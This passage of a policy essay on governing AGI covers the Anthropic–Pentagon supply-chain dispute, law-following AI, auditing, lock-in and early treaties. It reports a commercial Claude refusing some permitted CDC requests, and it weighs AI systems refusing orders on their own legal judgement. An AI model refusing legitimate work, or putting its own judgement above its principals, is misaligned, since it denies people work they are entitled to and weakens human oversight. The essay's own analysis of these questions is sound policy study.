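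Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

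The government argues that elected officials, rather than a vendor such as Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting either of the forbidden uses and said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). But Common Dreams reported that he also said the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

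Another worry is that an officer with minutes to act cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Michael told the court that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. People who distrust the Trump administration also have some reason to accept this principle, because a company that can forbid surveillance can also forbid something that a better government needs to do, and voters cannot remove its directors.

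The company argues that "lawful" is too weak a limit while the law lags behind the technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. But he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. He thought they might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI could not run them safely and that, without proper oversight, they would lack the judgement of professional troops.

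Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. The law already forbids tapping phones without a warrant. But if the term includes analysing data that the government has bought, much mass surveillance is legal, and a contract for all lawful uses would allow it.

The two exceptions were a weak limit on the government because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Fortune described Anthropic as the last of the four not to supply the new network. If each of four suppliers independently had an even chance of refusing some use, at least one would accept it fifteen times in sixteen.

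#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. In April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Full rulings came later.

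| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The designation under a 2010 procurement law, and the orders of 27 February | The designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
| Result | For Anthropic on four of five claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | Yes, because the law does not require a bad motive |
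| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, the government argued instead that a future version might contain sabotage. Lin found that the written case for the designation was four pages long and that officials had prepared it after the announcement. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

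The D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they were applying a different law. They considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

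On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. By late November the court had not announced a decision.

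Neither ruling settles whether a government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about its whole population. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the company's right to refuse but wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's AI for the same purpose. The penalties may still discourage other companies from refusing. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that they would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

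### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A limit built into the AI itself would be harder to ignore than one written in a contract. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", AI agents that refuse to break the law even when doing so would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which has always assumed that human agents keep a personal duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them.

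Suppose a minister tells the tax office's AI to freeze the bank accounts of everyone who has donated to the opposition. A law-following AI would look for a statute or court order that permits this, find none and refuse. Such AI is the most direct replacement for the officials who might have refused, because it doesn't need courage to do so and the same model can fill thousands of posts, though any flaw in the model would also be present in all of them.

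The harder cases are orders backed by a legal opinion. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that CIA interrogators could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, advice the department later withdrew. A law-following AI's response would have depended on whose reading of the law it accepted.

| Whose reading the AI accepts | What it does with an abusive order that government lawyers have approved | Main weakness |
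|---|---|---|
| The government's lawyers | Obeys | The ruler appoints them |
| The developer | Follows the company's view | Nobody elected the company, and the government can punish it |
| Its own | Refuses if it finds the order illegal | Nobody can easily predict or appeal its judgement |
| The courts | Waits for a ruling, or obeys until there is one | Judges are slow and can disagree |

Courts have the best claim to decide whether an order is lawful, but Lin's final ruling came six months after the orders it struck down. What the AI does in the meantime could matter more than the ruling. If it obeys until a judge stops it, a government can finish an election-week crackdown before the first hearing. If it refuses until a judge approves, it may block a lawful response to an emergency. A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to obey doubtful orders that officials can reverse later, such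 as an order to delay a permit, and to refuse doubtful orders to use force until a court has ruled.

The AI will also refuse some requests by mistake. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that rejected some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help it work around this. Any government will want an override for such cases, but a ruler who controls the override can also use it for unlawful orders, so a court or a cross-party committee would have to control it instead. A government that has the model's parameters could also train the model to stop refusing, so outsiders would need the right to test the version in use.

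An AI that follows the law perfectly would protect people only as well as the law does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may miss acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI's speed or scale. Much of the law also depends on intent, which is hard to apply to machines. One AI agent might buy location data, a second match it to names, and a third list everyone who attended a protest, with each step legal by itself. Law-following AI would therefore have met the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, but Amodei's worry about bought data would have remained unless Congress or the courts addressed it.

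Governments may not adopt such systems without pressure. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, and notes that this has not happened. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make developers more cautious about building in refusals, because the majority counted it against Anthropic that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". An AI that refused only illegal acts would be easier to defend, but a department that read the law differently could still call it unreliable.

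### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

Suppose the licensing agency from the earlier example, which makes 10,000 decisions a day with AI, unlawfully refuses licences to 100 critics of the government every day. An auditor who checks 50 random files a day by hand will find one of these refusals about every two days, and each will look like an isolated error. An auditor with AI could review all 10,000 decisions, find the 100 and notice what the applicants have in common. If each review took 20,000 tokens at $40 per million, the work would cost $8,000 a day.

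Courts need similar help. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted for the Pentagon, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judges with their own engineers and a copy of the model could have measured how often it refused military tasks. The results would not have settled what the law means, the main point on which the two courts differed, but they would have been better evidence than each side's description.

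The auditors' AI would have to come from a different developer than the agency's, or the two might miss the same problems. The auditors would also need a legal right to the agency's data and a budget that the government could not cut in retaliation. Legislatures do not always want this capacity. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when a new majority stopped funding it. A legislature controlled by the ruler's party may also choose not to use AI that could find abuses.

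Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would spread checks on AI across several levels of government, as in a federal system. They acknowledge that their design assumes a state that can already divide power. Giving courts and auditors separate AI assumes this too, so it would help preserve a democracy but could hardly create one.

### Records that outsiders can inspect

Auditors also need to know what officials told the AI to do. A ministry's system could copy every instruction, and every change to its standing rules, into a log held by another body. Each entry can include a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so the fingerprints no longer match if someone deletes or alters an entry. An auditor could then find an order to target opposition donors even if the AI had obeyed it without objection. The Pentagon's version of Claude already records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic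 cannot see the score.

Lin's ruling shows how useful ordinary records can be. US law required the government to produce the documents behind its decision, and their dates showed that officials had written almost all of the justification after Hegseth's announcement. But Michael's "very close" email was missing from the government's file, and the judge had to admit it separately. An agency that chooses which records to hand over can leave out the most damaging ones, so there is good reason to have someone else keep the log.

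Secrecy is harder to overcome, because the most dangerous instructions would probably be classified. From 2006 a secret US court approved the bulk collection of millions of Americans' phone records, and its judges accepted the government's reading of the law for years. The public learned of this in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents, and in 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. AGI might one day do the jobs that give people like Snowden access to such secrets, which would leave fewer people able to expose them.

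### Posts that people keep

The law could reserve certain jobs for people. The most important are those where a refusal stops something serious, such as jobs that involve commanding troops, making arrests, counting votes or changing the instructions of the government's own AI. These jobs also matter most in the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

Suppose ten officers must all approve before automated police can use force against a crowd, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order. All ten would approve such an order about 3 per cent of the time. If the ruler replaces them with loyalists who each have a 1 per cent chance of refusing, that rises to about 90 per cent. Appointing officers independently of the ruler and protecting them from dismissal therefore matter as much as the number of officers.

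The officers also need enough time and information to refuse sensibly, which the licensing agency's fifty supervisors lacked. The machines must be unable to act without the officers. Reserved posts cost money, and the expense will seem harder to justify each year as the AI improves. A government that wants to abolish the posts could truthfully say that the people in them make more mistakes than the machines do.

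### Citizens' own access

Citizens with strong AI could do some of the checking themselves. A woman whose benefit payments had stopped could have an AI compare her case with thousands of others and file an appeal the same day. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues have argued for "agent advocates", AI agents that answer to their users instead of the company that supplies them. Such an advocate could also negotiate with a ministry's AI on more equal terms.

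A government can restrict which AI models its citizens use. When an order on foreign access made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, Americans lost them too. A government could also demand the supplier's records, although the privacy technology that Bullock and colleagues recommend would limit what the supplier could hand over. Open-weight models on people's own computers are safer from both restrictions and demands for records, but they are weaker than the best systems, and few households could run a large one.

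A legislature could bar the government from keeping for itself a model much better than those the public can buy. That would be risky for models that can find and exploit software flaws, since criminals would get them too. Courts, newspapers and legal aid groups could instead have supervised access to those models, as companies that defend networks already do. But someone would have to choose who gets access, and if the government did, it could leave out its critics.

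### The cost of limits in a race

A democracy that accepts limits like these may be competing with a state that has none. If a person must approve every shot at an incoming drone and takes 30 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second gets 1.5 kilometres closer. A rival that lets its weapons fire by themselves avoids that delay. Hegseth made a similar choice in his January memorandum on AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

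Other limits have much smaller drawbacks. Requiring a warrant to search data on citizens does not weaken a navy, and a day's delay before anyone can change the tax office's AI would rarely matter. A government could therefore accept strict limits on using AGI at home and looser ones on using it against foreign armed forces. The two uses would be hard to separate, because a drone that patrols a border can also patrol a city, and an agency that reads foreigners' messages also reads those of the citizens who write to them. Whether the strict limits apply would have to depend on where and against whom the government uses a system, regardless of which agency owns it.

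Punishing companies for setting limits can also weaken a country. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that the designation could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that companies could not keep their promises to build AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The government seemed to share part of their concern. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, about two months after Trump's order.

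Limits have sometimes made democracies stronger, too, as with wartime Britain in Mann's account, but that advantage would shrink if AGI did people's work.

A legislature could suspend some limits during a crisis and set a date for their return. Many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of those permanent in 2006. Competition over AGI has no obvious end, so powers that a government takes because of it could be even harder to remove.

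## Whether to settle these questions now or keep them open

Governments will make many decisions about AGI in a hurry, and some may be very hard to undo, as when emergency powers outlast the emergency. They could wait to settle the largest questions, such as whether machines may police citizens or whether one state may dominate the rest, until people understand them better. Or they could settle them now, while no government has AGI and each still has reason to bargain.

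### What "keeping a question open" can mean

People use the phrase for three different things:

- admitting doubt, which means not claiming to know the right answer
- holding off, which means not acting on any answer yet
- keeping the choice reversible, which means not letting anyone make an answer permanent

Holding off on a decision can make the outcome harder to reverse. Suppose a parliament doesn't know whether police robots should ever use force against citizens. It could ban them for five years while it studies the question. The ban would be a decision, but one that admits doubt and can be reversed. If parliament did nothing, the interior ministry could buy the robots and use them to keep the ruling party in power, and parliament would never get to decide.

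The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows how states can act on a question they have left open. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty leaves these claims unresolved. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, lets scientists work anywhere on the continent, and prevents countries from strengthening their claims through anything they do there while it is in force.

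Anthropic takes a similar approach in the document it uses to shape Claude's character. The company admits it is uncertain about parts of its approach, in some cases about "its very foundations", and asks Claude to give extra weight to avoiding unrecoverable situations. It also asks Claude not to resist correction. The company reasons that deferring to people loses little if Claude's values are good, and lets people fix those values if they are bad. But the document gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on safety. It therefore protects the company's ability to change its mind, which is much less than giving everyone else a say.

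### Lock-in and the long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "lock-in" for when a society's values or institutions become too rigid to change. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he argues that history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity", a claim that *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. The US Constitution fits the pattern. A few dozen men could argue over every clause in 1787, but an amendment now normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

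Even rigid regimes have changed because rulers died and their supporters changed their minds. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. A ruler's automated army might never waver. A regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them exactly, much as religions have preserved their scriptures. Two countries could also build AI to enforce a treaty between them, and it might keep doing so after both had come to regret the treaty.

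MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he expects many of these mechanisms to follow in quick succession. A reader replied that anyone who locks in their values will lose to rivals who can still adapt. That is a good objection as long as there are rivals. But MacAskill observes in his book, as quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that values would face much less pressure to change if the whole world shared them. Lock-in is therefore most likely if one state gains power over all the others, or if the leading states bind themselves together.

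Some philosophers want humanity to put off its most important choices for a very long time. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a definition of this "long reflection" as a period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, popularised the idea. In Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the long reflection comes after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe.

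The reflection would be hard to arrange because someone would have to stop everybody else from acting in the meantime. A body that could keep every country from settling space for ten thousand years would in effect be a world government, and whether to have one is among the questions the reflection is supposed to leave open. MacAskill's more recent goal, "viatopia", is less demanding. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes it as a temporary state of society from which people could guide themselves towards a very good future without having chosen it in advance. He told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like, but he still proposes treaties.

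### The case for leaving questions open

The argument for openness has four premises:

1. The facts that matter most are uncertain.
2. Nobody could undo some of the choices.
3. The people who would decide now are few, and most of those affected did not choose them.
4. People who decide later may know more.

The first three are hard to dispute. Sytsma's results, for example, depend mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens, and nobody knows whether it will. As for who decides, a handful of company executives and the leaders of the United States and China have most of the influence over frontier AI, and most of the world's people live in other countries.

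The fourth premise is weaker. People in 2040 may have excellent AI advisers but less power to act on the advice. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions lose the ability to challenge AI decisions as they delegate more of them. In his simulation, that loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, and common safeguards only delay this to 25 to 35 years. The dates depend on equations that Sahoo chose, so they are weak evidence about the real world. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a benefits office that has had no caseworkers for a decade has nobody who could take the work back. And if one faction wins control in the meantime, it will choose who decides later.

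Together the premises make a strong case against permanent decisions now. They don't show that governments should hold off, because that also requires nobody else to settle the matter first. Suppose a permanent rule adopted today has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and one adopted in ten years would have a 90 per cent chance. If r is the chance that somebody imposes a bad and irreversible rule during those ten years, waiting leads to the right rule with probability

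0.9 × (1 − r).

Waiting is better than deciding now only if r is below one third. If r is 40 per cent, waiting gives a 54 per cent chance of the right rule, which is worse than deciding now. But a temporary rule that cut r to 10 per cent would raise the chance to 81 per cent. The best choice in this example is to adopt a temporary rule now.

### Why some agreements have to come early

Some agreements are possible only while people are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to two great powers, either of which might gain a decisive strategic advantage over the other.

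In its example, each state controls 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner will end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Each state values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing 0. At even odds, the race is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each state 5,000.

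The table shows what happens as one state, A, becomes more likely to win. The last column assumes that each state gets the least it would accept and the two split the rest equally.

| A's chance of winning the race | Least A would accept | Gains from a deal, as a share of all resources | A's share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 37% | 82% |
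| 99% | 9,120 | 9% | 96% |

Waiting makes a deal less valuable even if neither state knows which will pull ahead. Suppose the odds are even today and a year from now one state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The gains from a deal will then fall from 98 to 60 per cent, whichever state is ahead. Forethought shows that, under its assumptions, the expected gains always shrink with time. A state that is already ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now and still do better than by waiting.

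The result depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk. If A valued each extra unit equally, an even chance of 10,000 would be worth as much to it as a certain 5,000, so it would gain nothing from the deal. In an intermediate case, where satisfaction is the square root of resources, A would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were below about 70 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the original example. Governments that expect to win and want to dominate would be unlikely to accept such a deal, whenever it was offered.

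Settling these questions early can also help within a country. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it is clear who could take control, those people will have a reason to oppose limits.

This reasoning resembles the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people who wanted the best average prospects would choose rules that maximise total welfare. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. In the AGI case, people following Rawls would first guarantee the loser's survival and independence, while people following Harsanyi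 could accept some risk to the loser if the total gains were large enough.

Real governments are only partly behind a veil of ignorance. Officials in Washington have some idea of who is ahead in the race to AGI, and officials in Malawi know that their country will not win it.

#### Keeping the winner to the deal

The winner might also break the deal, because a state with a decisive advantage has, by definition, almost no chance of failing if it tries to take everything. Even a small chance of failure could deter it. In the example, taking everything would raise its satisfaction only from 3.7 to 4, so an 8 per cent chance of failing and falling to 1 unit would outweigh the gain.

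Forethought suggests that the two states could grow in step, so that each could see and punish small breaches before either became dominant, or that they could hand enforcement to jointly designed AI. It is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but acknowledges that officials may find the AI-based methods too strange or untested. These methods also conflict with the case for keeping these questions open, because stronger enforcement makes a bad agreement harder to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this kind of AI-enforced treaty as a lock-in mechanism.

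People can also bargain badly when they do not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor government in debt might sell its claim to future AI income in the same way. Forethought suggests capping the share of a future claim that anyone can trade away at perhaps 10 per cent, and allowing an impartial body to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

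#### Who gains when there are no rules

If governments agree on nothing, whoever can act first decides in practice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but does not say clearly who owns what a company mines there. In 2015 the US Congress gave Americans the right to own material they extract from asteroids. Countries without rockets lost nothing that year, but if asteroid mining becomes profitable, they will have to negotiate against an established practice. The same could happen with AGI if its owners use it for surveillance or weapons before there are rules for either. Sytsma finds that a follower has to act early to stop a self-accelerating lead, which also suggests that leaving these questions open favors whoever is ahead.

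### Agreements that end or reopen

A temporary agreement is the obvious compromise, but its effect depends on what happens when the parties cannot agree on a new one.

| Clause | If the parties cannot agree | Whom this tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The agreement ends | Whoever does best without rules, usually the leader |
| Review date | The old terms continue | Whoever the old terms favour |
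| Trigger for new talks | The old terms continue unless the agreement provides otherwise | Often whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred |

In the two-state example, states that began with a 50–50 split might have to renegotiate it to about 70–30 after one had gained a 90 per cent chance of winning a race. Both would know this from the start, so each would have a reason to race for a better position before the deadline. Forethought warns that the original deal might then fail.

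Expiry works better when parties are not competing over the thing they have agreed to limit. The Antarctic Treaty let its main members call for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made the treaty possible, since nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. In 1991, when they could first request a review, none of them did, and they had just agreed to ban mining. But nobody was about to become rich or powerful from Antarctic minerals, whereas an AGI agreement might come up for review just as one member was gaining a lead over the others.

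#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder test, because it gave a few states a privilege they wanted to keep. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever while five states kept theirs. Under the compromise, members would decide by majority vote in 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not use that vote to end the treaty at once or rewrite its terms.

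At the 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Indonesia and several other states proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time, which would have given states without nuclear weapons regular chances to demand disarmament. More than 100 members supported an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted one without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews every five years and a set of goals, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

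China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the 1995 conference ended, and France resumed testing that September. Countries finished negotiating a test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty stayed in force.

States without nuclear weapons therefore gained some concessions from the 25-year clause, but they could use it only once. They had little choice but to extend the treaty, because it also protected them from one another. If Indonesia had let it lapse, Indonesia's neighbours would have been free to build bombs too. Followers in an AGI agreement would have the same problem if the agreement restrained their own rivals as well as the leader. Making the treaty permanent also helped states because they no longer had to prepare for a date on which the rules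 might disappear.

Followers would have more lasting leverage if the treaty made the leader's privileges lapse unless the other members renewed them. For instance, the leader's largest data centres might need new permission every two years from a majority of the other members. The nuclear powers probably would not have signed a treaty with such a clause in 1968, and a government confident of reaching AGI first would probably refuse one too. This is another reason to negotiate while governments are less confident.

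#### Talks that an event sets off

Twenty-five years is also far too long for AI. An agreement could instead require new talks when a specified event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defining the start of an intelligence explosion in advance, for example as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also propose rules on space resources that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's.

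MacAskill goes further in a proposal that Forethought published in January 2026. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month once a panel of experts declared that the threshold had been crossed. During that month it would hold a convention on issues including new weapons, space resources and how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates.

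A month is short for negotiating treaties, though governments could prepare drafts beforehand. It is also a serious loss for the leader if followers are only about four months behind. The threshold is hard to place because politicians may not take the talks seriously if it comes too early, and the leader may no longer need anyone's agreement if it comes too late. The expert panel would also depend on data from companies that would have to stop work if it ruled against them.

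### Who has standing to decide

In the two-state example, the two powers divide all 10,000 units and every other country gets nothing. Forethought's general argument for such deals is that both parties gain and nobody else is hurt, but the second claim is true only if the other countries would have received nothing anyway.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* similarly objects that MacAskill and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a company that writes the values of a widely used AI, to two presidents who agree on rules over dinner, and to people who want to wait, since waiting also affects everyone.

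Asking every government would still leave most of those affected without a vote. Forethought notes that most beings whose interests matter will live in the future, and that animals and perhaps digital minds would also lack representation. The best way to protect future people, who cannot speak for themselves yet, is to avoid decisions that bind them. But leaving out Bolivians and Nigerians is a choice, because they can be asked now.

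States without a technology can gain from speaking early, as they did with the deep seabed. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind, long before anyone could mine it commercially. A 1982 convention created an international authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the terms, and a 1994 agreement weakened the parts they disliked most. Poor countries kept a seat at the authority and a claim to some of the income. But the United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law.

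*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper, calls for countries to adopt an AI treaty quickly. It says the choices facing the world include whether, and under what conditions, to develop AI that vastly surpasses human capabilities. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later, as they did with the 1992 climate treaty. Such a convention would give countries without AGI a place in the talks from the start, but it would not stop the leading states from refusing to join or from ignoring the protocols.

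One way to reconcile wide consent with early action is to require more consent for decisions that are harder to undo. A government could set rules for its tax office's AI with its legislature's approval. Two leading states could agree on a three-year limit on training without asking anyone else, because others could still object when it came up for renewal. A permanent division of space resources, or an enforcement system that nobody could switch off, would need the agreement of nearly every country. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest allowing missions beyond the Solar System only with a high degree of international consensus.

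Even if every government agreed, that would not mean their people had consented. Many governments do not hold free elections, and AGI might make some of them impossible to remove. States that trail in AGI have good reason to want the leading state to promise to respect every state's sovereignty, but that promise could also protect undemocratic governments from foreign pressure to give their citizens a vote.
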